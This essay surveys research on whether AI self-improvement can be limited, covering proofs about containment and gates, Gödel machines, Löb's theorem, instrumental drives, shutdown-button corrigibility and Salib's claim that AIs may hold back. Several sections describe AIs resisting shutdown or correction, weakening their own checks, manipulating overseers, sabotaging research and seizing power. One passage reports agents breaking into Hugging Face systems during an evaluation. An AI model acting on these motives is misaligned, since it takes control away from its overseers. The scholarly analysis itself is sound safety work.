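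Brief contact with a teacher can be enough to improve a learner permanently. In another of Lu's examples, a learner must discover a hidden rule that sorts whole numbers into two groups. It knows that the rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and checks whether the sum is odd. The learner can ask a teacher which group a number belongs to. If it asks about 3, 5 and 6, two rules may fit all three answers. One adds the last two digits, the other looks only at the third from the end, and they put the number 1 in different groups. If the learner asks about 1, 2 and 4 instead, it can work out the rule and sort every whole number correctly from then on without the teacher.

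### Who checks the answers

Language models raise a more practical version of the question, because they can write their own training data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor that learns only to imitate its predecessor's output. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to each possible text, and R those of the successor. The average training loss is

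H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old ones, and is zero only when they are the same. Training minimizes the loss, so a perfectly trained successor is an exact copy of the old model.

A program that learns imperfectly from its own output may get worse. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation consists of N random samples from the last. Rare outputs drop out by chance, and on average the population loses 1/N of its remaining diversity each generation. With 1,000 samples, diversity falls by about 63% over 1,000 generations. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse.

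Outside data can prevent it. The survey reports Zenil's condition as an "unvanishing" stream of external signal, but the current version of the paper calls a condition of this kind too strong. The share of outside data can shrink towards zero, as long as the shares add up to a total that grows without limit. If outside data makes up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter and so on, only 1% of the model's original error is left after 99 generations, and the rest eventually disappears. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, their total stays limited, and half of the error remains forever.

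All of this applies to a system whose only aim is to imitate itself. Zenil and colleagues do not regard a chess program that plays against itself as closed in this sense, because the rules of chess determine the winner regardless of how the program evaluates the game. The same goes for a model that submits proofs to a proof checker or has a clock time its code. The paper's argument is therefore more modest than its subtitle, according to which self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". The argument is that a self-improving system has to propose explicit programs, rules or designs and test them against something other than its own judgment. A neural network can meet this condition, and the paper describes Fable and Astra, two systems from leading AI developers, as no longer purely statistical language models. An AI company that runs experiments and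 tests its code also meets the condition in much of its work.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Schaul imagines a system that receives nothing from outside once it has started. He argues, but does not prove, that an agent in this system can master any ability if it gets informative feedback that matches what an outside observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough memory and computing power. In his example, the system contains a proof checker and a list of conjectures, and the agent earns a reward for each new proof. The agent invents smaller results, proves them, builds on them, and may one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected with prime numbers.

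This is compatible with Mahoney's bound, because the discovery adds almost no algorithmic information. A short program that generated and checked every possible proof in order would find the same proof if it exists. The discovery is also compatible with Zenil's result, because Schaul uses "closed" to mean that no new information comes in, while Zenil and colleagues use it to mean that nothing independent checks the output. The proof checker in Schaul's system is an independent check, even though it is part of the system.

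Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty. In other subjects, the feedback usually comes from a stand-in for the observer, such as a trained judge, and the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. More training does not help, because the agent uses the feedback to correct its behaviour and has no way to correct the feedback. In 2024 Schaul thought no existing way of training language models was good enough. Human ratings match what people want, but people have to supply them. A model trained to predict those ratings can run without people, but the agent can exploit its mistakes.

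He proposes that the agent play many narrow games in language, each with its own reliable scoring rule, while a separate judge decides which games are worth playing. This makes each score easier to trust but leaves that judge as the weak point. Tools and experiments help more, since code that crashes has failed whatever any judge thinks. They help much less with questions like whether a successor will still follow instructions in ten years, because no quick test can settle them.

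### Does a system have to understand itself?

A system might be too complicated for its own intelligence to understand. Yampolskiy compares it to a squirrel, which cannot understand how its own brain works. He adds that a complete model of the system would take up all of its memory and would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that a system must cross a threshold of self-knowledge before it can keep improving. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

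A program can avoid the endless series of models, at least for its own code. Programmers have long written quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine contains a text with a gap in it and an instruction to print that text with a copy of the text in the gap. The program uses the same text twice, so it does not need an infinite stack of copies. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends this from printing to any computation a program might perform on its own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified version.

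They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They prove that such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of changes. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must contain a full description of itself and a means of carrying it out. They note that neither theorem guarantees that the changes are improvements, since the programs it can turn into include all the bad ones.

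Zhang and colleagues judge present language models to be only "quasi-introspective". The models have some sense of what they know, but they are unreliable at finding their own errors. There is also no established evidence that they can read or control their own weights, which are far larger than the text a model can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues add that a description made of numerical weights can only be approximate. That seems wrong for a digital model, because its weights are a finite string of bits that any computer can copy exactly.

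The larger difficulty is the assumption that the system is self-contained. A model that works in an AI company can help improve AI without having its own weights in view, just as people have improved AI for decades without a description of their own brains. The model's weights are stored in a file, and ordinary tools can copy, test and retrain them. A better successor may also come from a new training method, whose inventor need not know what any particular weight in the old model does.

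### Access as a place to impose a limit

A sealed system cannot learn facts that do not follow from what it starts with, and it cannot leave its layer. A connected system can learn only what its connections supply, and only as fast as they supply it. Yampolskiy asked in 2015 whether an isolated system could improve itself at all, and whether people could use access to outside information to control how fast a system improves.

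How much a system needs from the outside world depends on what it is researching. A system that designs drugs needs laboratory measurements, and if a cell culture takes a week to grow, a more intelligent system still has to wait a week. Whoever runs the laboratory can therefore set the pace. Research on training methods needs much less from outside. A sealed data centre with a large store of text could train thousands of small models, compare them on text it had held back, and keep the methods that worked best. In Mahoney's proof, these experiments are just computation. Restricting access to the outside world would therefore have the least effect on software improvements, which Forethought considers the largest source of growth.

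The timing of the restriction also matters. The seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 1999 could have started with very little knowledge. A current language model has already trained on a large part of what people have published, so sealing it off withholds only new or secret information. An AI company that sealed its systems completely would also lose its customers, its new data and the ideas of its own researchers.

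Still, access is easier to observe than intelligence. An operator can count the queries, files and experimental results that pass into or out of the system, and can refuse some of them, but it is harder to judge which ones matter. In Lu's example, two rules agreed on every question the learner had asked, and one more answer was enough to tell them apart.

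## Proofs about whether a built-in limit survives rewriting

Restricting access only works while someone guards the connections. A limit inside the program, such as a line of code that halts it at a chosen level, needs no guard, but the program may rewrite that line. Someone would have to check that the limit still works in each new version before it runs. If the versions come quickly, a program would have to do the checking.

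### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. You could then write a program D that takes a program's code, uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. Therefore, no program H can be correct for every program and input.

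The proof rules out any single method that works for all programs, but some programs are still predictable. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written, and some programs have it but others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. A computer can easily check whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines, because that depends only on the code, but it cannot always check whether the program will ever print the number 7, or whether a successor will always obey a limit.

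### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply these results to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assume the best case, in which programmers can state exactly what counts as harm. Containing an AI then requires one procedure that reads any program, together with data about the world, and decides whether running it would harm people, and a second that blocks the program if it would.

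To show that the deciding procedure cannot exist, they take any program T and input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, which does two things:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. It runs a routine that harms people.

HaltHarm is a program that runs another program, T, on input I in isolation, where T can harm nobody, and then runs a harmful routine if T stops. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops on I. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

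Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible in principle. To show how hard even small programs are to predict, they describe "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and as of 2016 researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 other five-state machines. The example is weaker now, because in 2024 a group of volunteers proved that no five-state machine runs longer before it stops. They settled every case in this class without a general method for all programs.

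### A checker that may refuse

The theorem concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every program. Turing's and Rice's results do not rule out a safety checker that answers only "proven safe" or "not proven" and blocks every program in the second group. Such a checker would block HaltHarm, along with many harmless programs that it cannot analyse. If its rules of proof are sound and its definition of harm is right, it never lets a harmful program through.

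Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a version of this reply. They accept that engineers already prove programs correct in areas such as train scheduling, but argue that these methods work only for very restricted programs. A superintelligence, they say, would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

That answer seems too quick. People can write simple programs in a general language, and developers choose which programs to build. They can also prove something about a small part of a system that is too complicated to analyse as a whole. Suppose every command to a motor passes through a routine that replaces any speed above 100 with 100. The routine never passes on a speed above 100, however intelligent the system that issued the command. Writing such a routine for "harm", which can depend on what people do with a program's advice, is much harder, and the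 proof assumed this difficulty away.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a "gate", an automatic evaluator that must accept or reject every proposed successor. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate can be both sound and complete.

The proof constructs a successor that contains the gate's code. The successor computes the gate's verdict on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The result also holds for a gate that uses random numbers and errs at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes this successor harder to construct, but it still exists. The theorem does not cover decisions made by a person, but that is not evidence that a person would decide better.

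A gate can easily be sound without being complete. One that requires a valid proof of improvement with each proposal is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Someone who mainly wants a limit to hold can accept this. A company may find it harder to accept, because a competitor with a looser gate can adopt changes that the strict gate rejects.

### Too many cases to test

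The halting problem arises because programs may run without a time limit. If a gate only has to check what a program does in its first million steps, it can run those steps and observe the result. Moser and colleagues show that with such a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can find an improvement whenever the list contains one and never return a false one, judged by the time-limited score. The troublesome successor can no longer defeat the gate, because it would have to run the gate inside itself and would run out of time. Scarce computing power therefore helps the checker, provided the checker has more of it than the programs it checks.

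But a time limit can hide a decline in ability. In an example based on theirs, the first version of a system solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each successor solves one more task quickly and loses the ability to solve another. Every update passes the gate, and after five updates the score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve at all falls from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

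Physics also limits testing, because each run covers only one input. A program that reads 400 bits, or about 50 characters of plain text, has

2^400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^120

possible inputs. Lloyd, who calculated the limits of the "ultimate laptop", has estimated that the observable universe can have performed roughly 10^120 operations in its whole history. Even if each test took a single operation, testing every input would take more than that. Better chips will not solve this problem, and a language model reads far more than 50 characters.

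A proof can cover all these inputs if it uses the program's structure. The proof for the motor routine needs only two cases. If the requested speed is above 100, the routine passes on 100. Otherwise, it passes on the requested speed, which is at most 100. Nobody has found structure in a large language model's billions of weights that would support a similar proof that the model always follows instructions.

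### A machine that acts only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system around proofs. One part of its initial program works on its tasks, and another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well the machine does over its lifetime. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

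utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search

A rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the part that searches for proofs. If the machine keeps searching, it might find a better rewrite later, so a proof must show that making the present rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

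An ordinary line of code would not be enough to limit such a machine. If the line halts the machine at a certain level and the utility function does not mention that level, the line only reduces the machine's future reward. There may then be a short proof that deleting the line is an improvement.

The limit would have to be part of the utility function, for example as a penalty, larger than any possible reward, for using more than 1,000 chips. The machine can change even its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. A rewrite that removed the penalty and led the machine to use more chips would fail this test. Without a penalty, the machine might well expand. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends ten years building faster hardware.

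The penalty works only if the axioms are true. If they define the number of chips as the number stored in a certain memory cell, a false entry in that cell satisfies them. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects more generally that proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is less of a problem for proofs about the program's own code, since the machine has the exact text.

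Proof search also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of the time that shrinks with its length. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the shortest program that writes the required proof is 30 instructions long. Its share is 10^-30. If it needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the whole search takes about 10^33 steps. At 10^19 steps per second, that would take about three million years.

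Each additional instruction makes the search ten times longer. Chips at Landauer's limit would be 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than present ones, but this would allow only about six more instructions for the same energy. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first find a proof that the replacement is worthwhile. Programmers could help by supplying useful methods at the start. Even so, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes obtaining a suitable model and proof as the main practical difficulty for complex learning systems.

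### Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes another obstacle, which unlimited computing power would not remove. The paper calls agents "tiling" if each one approves a successor much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations the agent cannot foresee, so the agent cannot check every action in advance and needs a general argument. One possible argument is that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the action will be safe.

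The agent cannot prove that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can already prove P itself. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

L: "If T proves L, then P is true."

Now suppose T can prove that if T proves P, then P is true. The argument continues inside T:

1. If T proves L, T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical.
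2. L and the fact that T proves L together imply P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
3. By the assumption, P is then true. So if T proves L, P is true.
4. That statement is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P, so T has proved P.

If T could show that all its proofs were reliable, it could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1 and "every action is safe".

The agent can get around this by starting with stronger axioms: T plus the statement that everything T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a version with still weaker axioms, so each version can prove less than the last, even if it knows more about the world. If the first agent starts with 100 such statements, each saying that everything provable from T and the earlier statements is true, the chain of approvals ends after 100 generations.

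Löb's theorem also suggests that the proof a Gödel machine needs before a rewrite may not exist if the rewrite puts a new proof searcher in charge of future changes. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers the later rewrites that follow from it, but this is true only once the machine has such a proof.

The obstacle only holds back a system that requires a proof before it changes. Self-improvement can go on without proofs, as when AI companies replace their models every few months without proving anything about them. The obstacle therefore makes a limit harder to impose but does not slow a system without one.

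### Proposed repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the weakening in special cases, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two of their constructions. Each is an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of logical strength. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

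A related solution is to keep one permanent checker that must approve every action of every later version. Then no version needs to prove that its successor is trustworthy. People can trust the checker for their own reasons, just as mathematicians rely on arithmetic although arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But the checker's logic never improves, and the system must have no way to alter or bypass the checker.

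Another approach weakens the agent's logic. Löb's theorem depends on a few principles about proof, such as that if T proves a statement, T can also prove that the statement is provable in T. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which share these principles, become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid this inconsistency while still describing human-like knowledge and belief.

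Agents could also reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block such an agent. Armstrong did not show that the agent would approve its successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results about such approval for agents that maximize expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a probabilistic method from 2013 as only a partial way around the obstacle.

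*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder problem that would remain even after a complete solution for similar successors. A seed AI has to build a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals, and it may not fully understand those goals itself. None of the repairs yet applies to a trained neural network, which has no list of axioms.

### When an agent can change its own goals

Whether a limit survives also depends on how the system evaluates a change to its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent mathematically. A chess program, for example, might score the future by the number of games it wins and be able to replace this score with one that is always at its maximum.

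- **Hedonistic agents** judge the future by whatever utility function they will have then. The program makes the replacement, because its future self will be perfectly satisfied.
- **Ignorant agents** do not take into account that changing themselves will change their later behaviour. The program may make the replacement by accident.
- **Realistic agents** foresee how they will behave after the change but judge the result by their present utility function. The program keeps its goal, because a future self with the new score would have no reason to win.

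Only the realistic agents reliably avoid harmful changes to themselves. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result, that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges the change by its current one and modifies itself only for a strict gain.

These results apply to idealised agents that have an explicit utility function and choose the best available action. A trained language model has no such function stored in its weights, so it is unclear which of the three kinds of agent it resembles. The proofs also cover only what the utility function contains. A realistic agent has no reason to preserve a limit that people added elsewhere, and it will preserve a badly written utility function as reliably as a good one.

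### Tests in place of proofs

Because proofs are hard to find, some researchers use tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and keeps changes based on test results. But if a system tries enough changes, some will look better by luck. A test with a 5% chance of passing a useless change will, on average, pass one in every 20.

Wu and colleagues solve this with an error budget for the system's whole lifetime. If people accept a 5% chance that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement, the allowance for the kth attempt can be

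0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first attempt may use 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, and the tenth about 0.045%. However many attempts there are, the allowances never add up to more than 5%.

In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it adopted changes after only a quick screening, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%. But the budget required about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the budget, so the budget's guarantee for the whole run brought no visible benefit in this experiment.

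They also tried the method on an image classifier. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, the first candidate was right 3,941 times when the old version was wrong, and the reverse happened 954 times. The gate accepted this candidate. For the next candidate the numbers were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it, although this candidate had looked slightly better during development. This was a single run with two attempts, so it shows that the procedure works but not how reliable it is over a long series of changes.

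Confirming a small improvement takes a lot of evidence. According to a formula in the paper, about 240,000 comparisons are enough for a true gain of one percentage point to have a 90% chance of passing the first test. A gain half that size needs four times as many. As the improvements and the error allowance shrink, checking takes up more and more of the available computing power.

The guarantee also covers only the average score, so a version that improves on average may still fail disastrously in rare cases. To be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than one case in a million, you need about three million tests without a failure. Those tests must resemble the situations the system will later encounter, which is difficult to arrange for a system more capable than any before it.

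### Improvements that make learning harder

A change can improve a system's score and still make it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Suppose a program sorts points on a line into two groups using the sign of a polynomial. With 20 points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any grouping, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect correct answers for new points. Yet a program that judges changes only by fit may keep raising the degree.

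Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach stays below some fixed number. They propose accepting a new version only if it does better on separate data by a set margin and belongs to a family whose flexibility is capped in advance.

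The gates also limit the number of changes. Suppose the system starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 10%, and every accepted change must reduce the true error by at least one percentage point. The system can then make at most 20 changes.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human correction. If a system changes itself until it can fit almost anything, it may learn to satisfy a finite set of corrections without behaving better in new situations. But losing the guarantee does not mean that learning will fail. Large neural networks are able to fit random labels, and they still do well on new examples.

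All these gates depend on something the system cannot change. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers systems in which the language model stays frozen and only its prompts, tools and surrounding code change. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that can modify its gate may have a reason to weaken it. A second gate could guard the first, but it would need a guard too, and they do not claim to have solved this problem. People can end the regress by running the gate on a separate machine they control, but then the limit is no longer built into the system and lasts only as long as they keep control of that machine.

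## Arguments from what a self-improving system would want

A capable system might have a reason to take over the machine that runs its gate. Several writers have tried to work out what reasons a self-improving system would have, whatever its design. When they say that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, they assume only that it chooses actions that serve its goal, not that it has feelings.

### Why a capable agent might resist a limit

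The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, prevent people from switching them off, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", which he defined as tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. A better algorithm would help it in every future game, so it also has a strong reason to improve itself. Omohundro did not expect restrictions to prevent this. If programmers hide the robot's code from it, getting access becomes another problem for it to solve. If they give it an aversion to editing its code,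 it might build a second program to do the forbidden calculations. He called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, and advised people to work on the systems' goals instead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. An agent's final goal can be almost anything, however intelligent the agent is. But survival, greater intelligence and more resources help with so many final goals that very different agents are likely to seek them. Bostrom makes his strongest claim about greater intelligence only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

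### A lasting goal that more ability would serve

The argument is often stated without such conditions. For example, the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that you can probably achieve whatever you want better if you make yourself smarter. But that depends on how long you have to pursue the goal. Suppose the chess robot plays 100 games a day and wins half of them, and a ten-day break to improve itself would raise its winning rate to 60%. Over 1,000 days, the break raises its total from 50,000 wins to 59,400. If its owner will retire it after 20 days, the break lowers its total from 1,000 wins to 600. The robot then has no reason to take the break unless it can get its owner to keep it longer.

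A self-improving system would have reason to resist a limit on its growth only if, in addition, more ability serves its goal and the limit is not part of that goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions AIs whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible, and these would limit their own growth. The Gödel machine's utility function includes a penalty for extra chips, which makes that limit part of the goal.

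Omohundro and Bostrom describe what a certain kind of agent would tend to do, but they do not show that any existing AI is such an agent. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looks for weaknesses in the theory from four directions, including "the messy case of human motivations". People are intelligent, but their goals conflict and change, and many pass up chances to become more capable.

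Only observation can show whether a particular system behaves as the theory predicts. During a security evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident, said the agents had worked to get better internet infrastructure for themselves because it might be generally useful. That resembles the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described, although the agents were trying to pass a test and were not redesigning themselves.

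### "Improve to level X, then stop"

A self-improving system can pause at a chosen level, as Yampolskiy describes, only if it has a way to measure that level, its goal does not make stopping a loss, and its successors inherit both the measure and the goal.

A single number is a poor measure of an AI's ability. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) compares an AI that solves ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100 with one that solves nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the last. Their averages are almost the same, but the first would make a safer driver and the second a better scientist. Once an AI surpasses people, there are also few tasks of known difficulty left to test it on. An AI that would gain from further improvement would also gain from scoring just below a limit set on its score.

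An AI loses something by stopping at X if X only restricts its pursuit of another goal. If reaching X is the whole goal, the AI loses nothing by stopping, but it may still have reason to check that it has succeeded. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib describes an AI whose task is to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work.

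This happens because an AI with a finite target can still be unsure whether it has reached it. Suppose a clean room is worth 1 point and a dusty one nothing. A robot that is 99.9% sure the room is clean expects 0.999 points. If a better sensor would make it 99.99% sure, it would expect 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009 points, but a robot that only maximizes its expected points will build the sensor, because nothing counts against doing so. Programmers could deduct 0.001 points for the sensor, which is more than the gain. The deduction would have to apply to everything the robot can use, including any machines it builds to do the checking.

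*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI gained control of its own off-button, it would press the button and do nothing else, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown. One objection is that the AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving dangerously. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems.

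### Agents that accept correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not deceive its programmers, and preserves their ability to shut it down even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents. They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

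One design gives the agent a score for its work if nobody presses the button and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent able to influence the button at some cost will do so if the shutdown score is too low or too high. Suppose the work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 5 points' worth of work, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected scores are then:

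| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **60** | **87.5** | 27.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | **144.5** |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. This balance would not last, because the value of the work changes as the agent learns and acts. A method from Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, restores the balance for every action a by adding to the shutdown score

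f(a) = E[work score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if somebody presses]

where E means the expected value once the agent has taken action a. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay anything to influence the press.

But the agent also won't give up even a small gain to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Software that obeys the button is worth 100 points, while software that ignores the button saves a little time and is worth 100.01. The programmers have scored the second option at minus one million if the button is pressed. The adjustment cancels this penalty, so the agent expects 100.01 points even if someone presses the button, and it writes the software that ignores the button. The agent would make the same choice if it were writing its own successor.

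The agent may also press the button itself to avoid a low score. In another example from the paper, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. It can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected work score if nobody presses is 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 points instead of 5.

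Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They also could not say how much effort an agent should put into making its successors obey. If this must come before everything else, the agent may keep checking forever that it can still shut down. An instruction to stop at level X would raise the same question each time the system built a new version.

### Why an AI might hold back

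A system that wants to protect its goals can also have a reason not to improve itself. Omohundro expected a system to think carefully before changing itself, because even a subtle change to its goals would ruin its whole future, judged by its current goals. Salib goes further and argues that a more capable successor may have different goals and be too powerful to stop, so it threatens an AI in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people.

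An AI seems to have an advantage over people, since it could copy its own goal into its successor. Salib gives two reasons why this may fail. If the original's goal is to maximize the paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same goal will compete with it for steel. The AI's real goal may also differ from the one its programmers wrote down. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, because it had learned to value the keys themselves. An AI that learned its goal this way could copy its reward formula exactly and still produce a successor that valued something else.

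According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning a successor (making sure that it has the right goals). The AI deliberately holds back only if it gains the first two before the third, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Salib also predicts a pause if the AI sees the risk, then learns to align successors, then becomes able to improve itself. But that AI can already align a successor by the time it can improve itself, so it has no reason to wait.

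Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to see the risk first, then to improve AI, and then to align it. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Aligned, capable AI is also only one kind of capable AI, so it should be harder to build than capable AI in general. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". In an interview with Lawfare, which published the paper, he made the milder claim that the danger would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests.

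So far, AI models have not held back in this way. GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another, and newer models write much of the code for their successors when people ask them to. Salib's argument does not cover AIs that people use as tools and that don't understand their own goals. It may apply to later systems that pursue their own goals, but Salib suggests that these systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code to stop people from building better AIs. An AI that refuses to improve itself may also refuse to let people correct it.

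### When the reluctance gives way

An AI that solves the alignment problem has no reason to delay improving itself. It may even accept being replaced if its goal concerns the world rather than itself. For example, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible, whoever makes them, loses nothing when a better system with the same goal replaces it. Salib considers such goals less likely because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

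Turchin describes the choice as a comparison of probabilities for an AI that plans to take power from people, though it works for other goals too. The AI holds back if

p(success now) > p(success after improvement) × p(improvement does not go wrong)

An AI with a 50% chance of reaching its goal should not attempt an improvement that would raise that chance to 90% but goes wrong half the time, because its overall chance would fall to 45% (0.9 × 0.5). If its present chance is 1%, the same improvement is worth trying even if it goes wrong 95% of the time, because its overall chance would rise to 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05). Turchin lists an AI that is too weak for its goal, or that expects people to switch it off before it finishes, among those most likely to start improving. Threatening to shut a system down to prevent it from improving itself could therefore encourage it to do so.

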